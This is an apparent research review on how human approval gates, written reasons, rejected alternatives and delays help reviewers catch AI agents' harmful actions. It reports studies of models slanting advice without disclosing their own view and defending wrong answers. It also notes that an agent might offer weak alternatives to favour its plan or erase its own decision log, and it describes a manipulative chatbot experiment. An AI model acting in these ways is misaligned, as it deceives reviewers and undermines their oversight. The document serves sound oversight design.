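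Doctors do respond to some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how they process common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% when the patient had not (calculated by subtraction from the published table). Most overrides therefore involved patients who had already taken such a drug, which is a relevant consideration but not always a good enough reason to override.

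Blocking a prescription is more dependable than asking the prescriber to reconsider it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The levels covered different kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blocking, but the differences are very large.

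A text box halved unnecessary antibiotic prescribing, but doctors in Riyadh typed random letters into the ones they had to fill in when overriding alerts. The difference may mainly be because the antibiotic prompt appeared less often, because it was right more often, or because colleagues would see what the doctor wrote or that the doctor had written nothing. The alert studies had no comparison group that could override without a reason, so they can't show that the requirement had no effect. They do show that the presence of text in a decision log is poor evidence that anyone thought about the decision.

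### Answering to someone

Psychologists who research accountability study the effect of having to justify a decision. Some of their studies concern automated advice, which is closer to AI approval than prescribing is.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how readily people follow a faulty aid when nobody has made them accountable. Students carried out a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. They guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain their errors.

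In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported a similar experiment in which they told some participants that they would have to account for their performance. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. They were less likely to miss an event that the aid had missed or to follow a wrong instruction from it.

The effect did not carry over to professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether the experiment had made them so, did more checking. But this finding was post hoc, and careful people may be more likely to say that they feel accountable. Professionals may already feel answerable for their work, in which case requiring a written reason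 would add little when the reviewers are experts.

A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock helps explain such mixed results. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask, and people should not know its views. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to agree with it, and if they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

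A text box that appears after the reviewer clicks "approve" does not meet the first condition. The last condition is harder to meet when everyone at a company knows that management wants the agent's work to go ahead. *Do the Right Thing* tested accountability on advertising agency staff and found that it could lead them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate.

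### Judging the reasoning or the result

Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for whether it turned out right. A written rationale is a form of process accountability. Many psychologists have preferred process accountability because people who fear a bad result may become anxious or cling to earlier mistakes.

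A large forecasting tournament had a different result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues had 1,850 people predict world events for ten months. They scored one group only on accuracy, a second on process, and a third on both. Half of the process score came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons. On a scale where zero is perfect and two is the worst possible, the combined forecasts scored 0.277 for the accuracy group, 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group. People who had to write good reasons thus made worse predictions than those scored only on accuracy, although their reasons were more useful to others.

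The advantage of process accountability also seems to depend on the task. Three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that it improved judgments when each piece of information counted separately, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one piece depended on another. The agent's request to send a file to the auditor was harmful only because of how its items combined, so a reviewer could write a careful reason covering each item and still approve the request.

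Unlike forecasters, who learn who was right when the event happens, a reviewer who wrongly approves an action may never find out. An employer therefore can't easily hold reviewers accountable for outcomes without seeding errors for them to catch. Seeding also addresses a motivation problem. Research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as overseers when the AI becomes more reliable.

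Suppose careful checking takes one extra minute per request and raises the chance of catching a harmful one by 50 percentage points. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer has to check 2,000 requests for each extra catch, so the reward for a catch would have to be worth 2,000 minutes of work to make careful checking worthwhile. Adding one seeded error per hundred requests, and rewarding reviewers for catching those too, reduces this to about 180 minutes.

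### Who has to write

The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend immigration action against individuals, which can include steps towards deportation. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the user manuals and a training guide, and published them with *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025). According to Privacy International, the documents show that officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. Privacy International also quotes lawyers for affected migrants, who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording any reasons.

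The Home Office maintains that IPIC does not make decisions. In a statement quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the department says that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages them to reject a recommendation when the action is inappropriate. This is consistent with Privacy International's account, since an employer can encourage staff to reject recommendations and still make rejection more work.

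The effect of the extra work can be put in a formula. Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is harmful, *L* the cost to the reviewer of approving a harmful one and *M* the cost of rejecting a harmless one. Let *r* be the effort of explaining a rejection and *a* the effort of explaining an approval. Approving then costs the reviewer *qL* + *a* on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *q*)*M* + *r*. A reviewer who considers only these costs will reject when

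*q* > (*M* + *r* − *a*) / (*L* + *M*).

Suppose *L* is 9, *M* is 1 and writing an explanation costs 0.5.

| Who must explain | Reviewer rejects when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or everyone | 10% |
| Only those who reject | 15% |
| Only those who approve | 5% |

A reviewer who sees a 12% chance of harm would reject the proposal under an even-handed rule but approve it under the rule that Privacy International describes. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. Approval gates for AI agents can have a mild version of this bias, because writing feedback with a rejection, as LangChain allows, takes longer than clicking "approve".

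The antibiotic trial had the opposite bias, because doctors had to write a reason only if they prescribed the drug. The easiest way to avoid writing was not to prescribe it, so some of the trial's success may have come from the nuisance of writing rather than from reflection. At an approval gate, reflection should help reviewers catch more harmful proposals without rejecting many more harmless ones, whereas the nuisance of writing a reason to approve would lead them to reject more of both.

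This also suggests why the drug alerts had so little effect. Doctors had to give a reason only when they overrode an alert, which should have encouraged them to accept it, but choosing a stock phrase took so little effort that the encouragement was tiny. To keep the bias against approval, a gate would need to require reasons that take some effort to write. Reviewers will put up with that effort for only a small number of requests, and irreversible actions are the obvious ones to choose. Requiring a reason for both approval and refusal removes the bias, but it also means reviewers must write reasons more often and have more chances to enter meaningless text such as "CCCC".

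### When the AI writes the reason

An approval request often includes a rationale written by the agent. Reading a reason is different from having to write one, and a field experiment suggests that reading one can make people less critical.

For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and their team worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals on global health. One group worked without AI advice, another saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each proposal, and a third also saw GPT-4's reasons.

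Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject a proposal. Explanations increased this reliance. Evaluators agreed most when an explanation was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, so they seem to have treated coherence as a sign of correctness. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that explained recommendations led to worse decisions than unexplained ones. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* adds that evaluators were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation if it came with a reason.

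In this experiment, "wrong" means that the AI disagreed with a panel of human experts, whose judgment of a young venture could be mistaken. Both groups with AI advice also did better than the group without it, so the result counts against the explanation more than against the advice. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about software when it removed the agent's explanations from its classifier's input.

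Asking the AI to justify its answer may not help either. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, describe a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When the consultants tried to check its output, it tended to give more forceful arguments for its answer instead of reconsidering it. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which are right more often but probably also more persuasive when wrong.

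If the gate required the reviewer's reason before showing the agent's, much as Herdagdelen and colleagues propose, the reviewer couldn't copy the agent's argument, and any disagreement between the two would be grounds to look again. But a reviewer may need some explanation to understand an unfamiliar command. The software could plainly describe the command's effects, using its own records, and withhold the agent's case for running it until the reviewer has written a reason.

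## Recording the options that were rejected

A reviewer can write a sincere reason for approving a deletion without asking whether archiving the data would do the same job. Having to record a rejected alternative should prompt that question. Psychological research supports this idea well, but attempts to turn it into a procedure have had mixed results.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that many errors of judgment happen because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people, one in which participants assessed new evidence on a social issue and one in which they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. In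 both experiments, this corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

That comparison matters for approval gates because the prompt "review carefully" is also a general appeal to do better. Imagining how the same evidence would look if it pointed the other way is a specific task, and people can tell whether they have done it.

Experts can benefit too. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a suggested figure. Experts who listed arguments against the figure were less swayed by it. The researchers attributed this to the facts people think of: a suggested figure brings to mind those that fit it, and listing objections adds some that don't. An agent's proposal may work in a similar way. A reviewer who reads "delete the idle accounts" probably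 thinks first of reasons to believe the accounts are idle.

But neither study asked people to name a different action. A reviewer who writes "we could archive them instead" has named an alternative but may not have thought about why deletion might be a mistake. The research supports recording an alternative only if doing so makes the reviewer look for such reasons.

### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies use a formal version of the idea called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the relevant evidence, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.

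Take the 300 "inactive" customers who turned out to have paid an invoice last month. A small matrix of explanations might look like this.

| Evidence | They forgot to cancel | They use the service through another program | The login records are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login recorded for three years | C | C | C |
| Something read their data yesterday | I | C | C |
| Other customers' login dates are up to date | C | C | I |
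| Inconsistencies | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fact in the first row made the accounts look safe to delete, but it fits every explanation, so it can't help to choose between them. Analysts call evidence diagnostic when it fits some explanations and not others. ACH ranks explanations by how little evidence contradicts them and ignores the evidence in their favour, since a wrong explanation can fit many facts. Here the second explanation ranks first, and deleting the accounts would cut off customers who are using the service.

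Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half were trained in ACH for half a day and used it, while the others worked as they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had.

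The published data show why the method struggles with this problem. In the table, a trait counts against a tribe when fewer than half of the tribe's members match the man on that trait. Dhami and colleagues calculated the probabilities in the last column by combining the traits with the population shares.

| Tribe | Share of population | Traits against, out of 12 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
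| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 31% |

Counting inconsistencies produces a three-way tie and puts the second most likely tribe last. Giving double weight to the strongest mismatches doesn't break the tie. The method also doesn't account for the population shares. Without them, even a perfect weighing of the traits would put the Acanda, the least likely tribe, narrowly ahead of the Conda.

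In the experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH analysts chose the right tribe (36%), compared with 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The groups were so small that the method could have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points without the experiment detecting it.

The evidence on bias was mixed. ACH analysts were more likely than the untrained group to consider how diagnostic the evidence was (80% against 32%) and to check whether their conclusion depended on a few doubtful items (60% against 4%). But only 12% used the population shares, compared with 52% of the untrained group. Just five of the 25 ACH analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The researchers found no such mismatches in the untrained group, among the cases they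 could check.

This is weak evidence against recording rejected alternatives, because the task supplied all four hypotheses and the instructions told both groups to explain why they had rejected the others. The experiment tested the scoring method, not the effect of considering alternatives. It suggests that an approval request shouldn't ask reviewers to fill in a grid and add up the marks. Dhami and colleagues recommend considering the opposite as a better-tested remedy.

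### Showing people an agent's other options

An experiment from November 2026 tested what happens when people see the choices an agent didn't make. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The teacher checks the price against the website and buys the tickets, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that every pupil lived in the state. The price was correct for state residents, so checking it could not reveal the problem.

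The experiment used data analysis, where such choices can change the answer. The 48 participants came mainly from a university and knew some statistics. They considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from positive to negative. Participants saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result for one question. For the other, they saw either three analyses or all nine, with the choices behind each. They stated their beliefs before and after seeing the analyses.

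The main measure was the weight people gave to an extreme result, where zero means they ignored it and one means they adopted it completely. Seeing alternatives lowered this weight by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). People's final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the nine results, but people reported hardly any more uncertainty.

However, people spent 138 seconds longer on the display with alternatives and rated the task 0.67 points more complex on a nine-point scale. At that rate, showing alternatives for 50 requests would add almost two hours, so reviewers could have time for them only on a few important actions. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought no clear further benefit.

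People rarely thought of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis. Another ten wanted to change the statistical model or the variables but didn't say how. An empty box labelled "alternatives considered" would probably collect many vague entries like these, at least from reviewers who are new to the subject.

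The questions had no right answer, so the experiment measured how much people relied on one result, not whether they caught an error. At least one participant chose the analysis closest to their existing belief. The participants also saw completed results, whereas for most irreversible actions a reviewer would have only predictions to compare. An agent can't delete a table, archive it and leave it alone to show the reviewer all three outcomes, unless it works on copies.

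### Forcing questions about a plan

In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published an experiment on questions that people had to answer before giving a final verdict on an AI's work. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

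| Group | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step |
| What if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer both kinds of question |

Overreliance, here meaning accepting work that contained an error, was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the group with no question, so the comparison doesn't show that either question was better than none.

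The researchers also measured whether people reconsidered their trust by asking them, before and after the question, how ready the work was for use. The assumptions group changed their rating more often than the group with no question (p = 0.03), but the difference was not significant after adjusting for differences between people and tasks. The groups reported similar overall effort. People rated the two questions together as most helpful, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

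An appendix appears to contradict the main result. It gives the assumptions group the lowest adjusted accuracy, at 33%, against 52% for the group with no question and 58% for the what-if group. The most likely explanation is that the appendix counts mistakes as correct answers, since the appendix also reverses which tasks people found harder. If so, the assumptions question may have helped more than the main analysis indicates. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the result is a weak basis for choosing a question.

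The what-if question is closer to a request for rejected alternatives, and it had the worst overreliance figures. In separate interviews, people often used it to check the plan's logic without working through the consequences of a different plan. A reviewer asked for alternatives might do the same. One way to use both ideas would be to ask what the proposed action assumes, then which option would be safest if that assumption were wrong. For the idle accounts, the assumption is that a customer who hasn't logged in isn't using the service.

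### A decision log entry

A fuller entry would include the fields that AWS recommends, plus what the reviewer saw, which options they rejected, what would change their mind and how things turned out. ACH already includes two of these additions. In its last steps, analysts explain why they rejected the other hypotheses and list future events that would count against their conclusion.

Suppose the agent has moved the company's idle accounts into a separate table and proposes to delete that table. The alternatives are to archive the table, rename it or wait. Renaming keeps all the data, but any program that still uses the old name will fail, which reveals that it depends on the table. In the entry, the reviewer rejects the deletion and approves renaming instead.

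| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | `DROP TABLE idle_accounts` on the live customer database (4,212 accounts) |
| Evidence shown | Last login dates; backup completed at 02:10 today; no use of the table by the website in 30 days; use by other programs not recorded |
| Option rejected: delete now | Restoring from backup would take about two hours, and we don't know whether other programs use the table |
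| Option rejected: archive, then delete | Keeps a copy, but programs that need the table would still fail, and restoring it would take about an hour |
| Option rejected: wait 14 days | Safe, but wouldn't show whether anything uses the table |
| Action approved | Rename the table to `idle_accounts_hold` for 14 days |
| Reviewer | J. Okafor, database administrator |
| Detection | 3 March, 10:14 |
| Sign-off | 3 March, 10:52 |
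| Conditions that would reverse the decision | Any program fails because it can't find the table before 17 March: restore the old name at once |
| Later outcome | 5 March: the monthly billing program failed; old name restored in four minutes; agent's request to delete withdrawn |

As with the ledger, the software should fill in the action, the evidence and the times from its own records. The evidence field should preserve what was on the reviewer's screen, because the database may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should also list what nobody checked, because in this example the gap in the usage records is the strongest reason not to delete.

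A condition for reversal needs to include a date and an event that someone will notice. "Restore if there are problems" is too vague to monitor. The outcome field also needs someone responsible for filling it in. Otherwise it will usually stay empty, because the reviewer has moved on by the time the result is known.

Renaming the table also carries risk. It interrupted billing for a few minutes, and the same test could be unacceptable on a hospital system. In that case, the reviewer would want to trace which programs use the table before changing anything.

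### What a log can do before and after the action

Two fields in the entry, the rejected options and the conditions for reversal, might prevent this mistake, but only if the reviewer has to complete them before the action runs. In this case, writing a reason against each option makes the reviewer compare how long recovery would take and notice that only renaming tests whether the table is in use. The other fields, such as the reviewer's name and the time, don't help the reviewer notice the billing program.

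After the action, an auditor can also use the log to tell whether a reviewer ignored a warning or never received one, problems that call for different remedies. The auditor can see whether the decision took 38 minutes or four seconds. The company can look for patterns across many entries. If one in ten renamed tables turned out to be still in use by a program, the company would have good reason to rename every table before deleting it.

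That learning is limited because the log records outcomes only for the option the reviewer chose. If a deletion goes smoothly, nobody finds out whether waiting would have been just as good. If it goes badly, an investigator who knows the outcome may think a rejected option was more obviously right than it looked at the time. The preserved evidence gives some protection against this.

A log could also affect who is held responsible, by protecting a reviewer who relied on incomplete evidence or counting against one who dismissed a safer option without a good reason. Reviewers who expect to be blamed may write defensively, listing options that are easy to dismiss and leaving out the one that nearly persuaded them. European law requires companies to keep certain logs. The log should be stored where the agent can't change or delete it. If the company kept it in the customer database, the agent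 might erase it along with the data.

### Weak alternatives from the same AI

People struggle to think of alternatives, so the agent could supply them, but it could list only options that make its own plan look sensible. An agent proposing to delete a table, for example, might offer only doing nothing or copying 4,212 accounts by hand. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because a model that has already chosen a plan may describe the other options less favourably.

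*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) found a related bias in the advice of six language models. The researchers first made each model choose a side on 220 contested questions, some about software design. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned towards one side asked for help thinking a question through. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when it conflicted with the side they had chosen, and in 16% when it matched. In 85% of the replies that argued against the user, the model didn't disclose that it had a view of its own.

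The size of the problem depends on the model. On public policy, three of the six models mostly followed the user's lean, one pushed its own side, and two usually gave no verdict. The experiment gave the models both sides of each question, so it shows how a model may slant its account of an alternative. It doesn't show whether a model would choose weak alternatives in the first place.

A second option may do little good even if it is serious. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. The participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but by 5.3 points when the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. People tended to fix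 on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The participants weren't experts and the model was small, but an approval request has the same structure when it puts the agent's proposal first and the alternatives underneath.

The objection therefore has some merit, though no study has tested it directly on approval requests. It applies less to the 48-participant experiment, because human experts designed the alternatives. It is unknown whether an agent's own list of alternatives would reduce overreliance as much.

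Pradhan and colleagues' results also suggest a partial remedy. When they asked the models to argue for a particular side, all six argued at nearly full strength, whichever side they had chosen themselves. The software could therefore ask for the best case for archiving in one fresh session and the best case for renaming in another, without mentioning which the agent prefers. This should make the descriptions fairer, but it can't add an option nobody has listed.

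For common types of action, people can write the list of alternatives in advance. Every request to delete a table could come with archiving, renaming and waiting already filled in, so the agent would not choose which options appear. Researchers in the antibiotic trial similarly displayed other treatments, although the effect was uncertain. A fixed list encourages stock answers, such as "not suitable" for every option, and it will miss options specific to the case. Reviewers could add an option of their own before they see the agent's argument.

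A company could test whether any of this works by planting requests in which a listed alternative is clearly better than the proposed action. Half the reviewers would see the agent's list and half the fixed one, and the company would vary the order of the options. It would then measure how often each group chose the better option and how often it wrongly rejected the proposed action.

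## Delay between alert, sign-off and execution

A hurried reviewer can type a reason and dismiss a list of alternatives in a few seconds. A company can also slow the decision itself by adding a delay at any of three points.

Suppose monitoring software reports at noon that the customer database is running out of space, and an agent proposes deleting an old table. The company could withhold the proposal for a while so that the reviewer first looks at the database and forms an independent view. It could show the proposal immediately but keep the "approve" button inactive for a while, which gives the reviewer time to check. Or it could accept the approval immediately and run the deletion at noon the next day, which leaves time for a colleague to object or for new information to emerge.

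A delay before the advice or before sign-off can prevent a mistake only by changing the reviewer's decision. A delay before execution also gives anyone who hears about the approval time to step in, so it can stop a mistake that the reviewer never reconsiders. Nearly all the experiments are about the reviewer, and most of their delays last seconds. Most delays that companies use come just before execution and last hours or days.

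### Waiting for the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and was right about which ingredient to remove 75% of the time. The rest of the time, it overlooked that ingredient and picked another from the plate.

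Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had a cognitive forcing function, a feature meant to interrupt quick, habitual judgment. One version showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. Another hid the suggestion until the participant asked for it. In a third, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

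| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers, and the share of people who followed the AI's mistake fell from 64% to 48%. People who had no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the forcing functions, so they seem to have led to more wrong answers when the AI was right. At an approval gate, this would mean that reviewers catch more of the AI's mistakes and probably also reject more correct actions.

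The researchers found no significant difference among the 30-second wait, advice on request and deciding first. Each person tried only two designs, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants also didn't know the wait was deliberate. The researchers excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, but a company can't remove careless reviewers from its results so easily.

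Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reported a more encouraging result in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, describes a series of online and in-person experiments on response time, in which people made simple visual judgments with an algorithm's advice. When the algorithm took longer to respond, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method with the algorithm's.

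People may also judge advice by how long it takes to arrive. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people, who judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less. The researchers suggest that people think prediction is easy for a computer, so they see no reason why a slow answer should be better. A reviewer who trusts all slow proposals less will reject more of both the harmful and the harmless ones.

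With a chatbot, by contrast, a longer delay improved people's opinions of the answers. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many of those who waited longer assumed that the AI was deliberating. The delay didn't change how often people sent prompts or copied text. The experiment didn't measure whether they caught errors, but NYU Tandon's account of the study, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, points out that people may trust a slow system more than its answers deserve.

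A pause meant to make a reviewer think could therefore make the agent look more careful. The obvious precaution is to explain the pause and give the reviewer something to do. For the old table, the screen could show its size and recent use, a question about whether anything still needs it, and a notice that the agent's proposal will appear in a minute. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explanation removes the effect on trust.

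### More time before sign-off

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested giving people extra time after they had seen the advice. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model that they were told was 85% accurate. Each person made 36 predictions in four blocks. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per prediction, depending on the block, and couldn't move on early. In eight cases that people had a good chance of getting right, the researchers reversed the model's correct prediction.

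Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time (calculated from the published accuracy), but participants disagreed with it only about 10% of the time, however long they had. More time apparently helped people reject errors they had the knowledge to recognise, but did little to help with other errors.

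The allotted time also seems to have been a maximum, so the result may show that 10 seconds was too short. It is weaker evidence on whether to delay someone who is ready to answer. Reviewers at an approval gate can usually take as long as they like, but they decide too quickly.

The second experiment had 479 participants. This time the model had less information about each student than the participants did, and the researchers tested giving participants more time when the model's confidence in its answer was low.

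| Group | Seconds per decision | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the model was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Advice, constant time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Advice, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Advice, more time when the model was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

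Without an explanation, extra time made almost no difference to people's accuracy when the model was unsure and wrong, which was 37.5% with 25 seconds and 36.4% with about 18. Accuracy on these predictions rose to 43.8% when people also saw that the model had low confidence, although the design can't separate the effect of that label from the effect of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that received advice.

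Seeing the advice reduced accuracy by much more. With 25 seconds each, people who saw no advice got 61.8% of these cases right, compared with 37.5% for people who saw wrong advice. Time after the advice didn't make up for having seen it, which is a reason to put a short delay before the agent's proposal appears.

Hurrying people seems to make them more likely to follow bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), participants used sets of rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under pressure saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien. The timer turned red at zero, but participants could still continue.

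In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw advice before answering followed inferior or wrong recommendations significantly more often under time pressure than without it. Under time pressure, they also followed such recommendations more often than people who had to answer before seeing the advice. Without time pressure, the two groups did not differ significantly. Answering first may therefore be most useful to reviewers in a hurry, though it slowed participants down and did not make them significantly more accurate overall. Someone who has already worked out an answer may also ignore good advice.

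An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute periods with and without the timers. People who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers were gone. If reviewers behave the same way, a rush in the morning could affect their approvals in the afternoon. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who often followed bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. An employer could use planted errors to find the reviewers who most need to decide before seeing the advice.

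### Experiments with newer AI

Researchers in 2026 tested variations on these ideas with chatbots, but none repeated the 30-second wait or used an approval gate. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is the closest test of deciding first. It had 393 people write an essay recommending a decision on a civic question, using documents that differed in reliability and viewpoint. Each participant had either 10 or 30 minutes, with access to a chatbot throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

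With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than people who had the chatbot from the start, but with 10 minutes the chatbot users did better. Extra time greatly improved the work of people who started alone but did little for those who had the chatbot throughout. Extra time after the advice also did little for Rastogi's participants. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, so reviewers probably can't tell whether early advice has affected their own judgment.

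The experiment supports holding back the agent's proposal only if the reviewer has time to study the case first. A reviewer with two minutes might do better to see it immediately. Writing an essay is also much more open-ended than approving a deletion, and the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers catch bad proposals.

Results on other forcing functions are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance into booking an expensive hotel with poor ratings. People who saw no warning followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning shown at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%. People who also had to write a reply to the warning did not behave detectably differently from those who saw no warning. The researchers suggest that writing the reply used up attention that people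 needed for the chatbot's message, but they didn't test this. With 30 people per group, they could also have missed a small benefit.

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, August 2026) tested six ways of slowing people down as they used a chatbot. The 24 participants wrote short paragraphs with GPT-4o. One design made them draft their own answer before seeing the chatbot's, and another hid the chatbot's answer again after every 15 seconds of reading. All six made the work slower and more demanding than an ordinary chatbot did, and on average slower than writing without AI. They also made people feel more ownership of the text. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught errors.

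People disliked the design that kept hiding the answer. One participant was preoccupied with "how to deal with this sudden loss of info", so the delay distracted them from the task. In a design that required prompts of at least 20 words, another participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters. Chen and Gero also considered making people wait a long time for each answer, but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion for a short exchange and risked feeling punitive. These objections are weaker for a deletion that happens once a month.

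These experiments all used either a simulated AI or, where the model is known, one well behind current models. The basic effect of a delay may carry over to current agents, because the delay acts on the person. But current agents make fewer mistakes, and those that remain are probably harder to spot than the ones in the food experiment. If one request in a thousand were harmful and a 30-second wait raised the catch rate by 19 percentage points, as the forcing functions did for right answers in the food experiment, reviewers would sit through about 5,300 waits, or 44 hours, for each extra catch. Even under that generous assumption, it makes sense to impose the wait only on actions that could do serious and lasting damage.

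### From seconds to days

The longest delay in these experiments was 20 minutes, which some people in the essay experiment spent working alone before they could use the chatbot. There seems to be no experiment on whether an overnight wait helps people catch an AI agent's mistakes.

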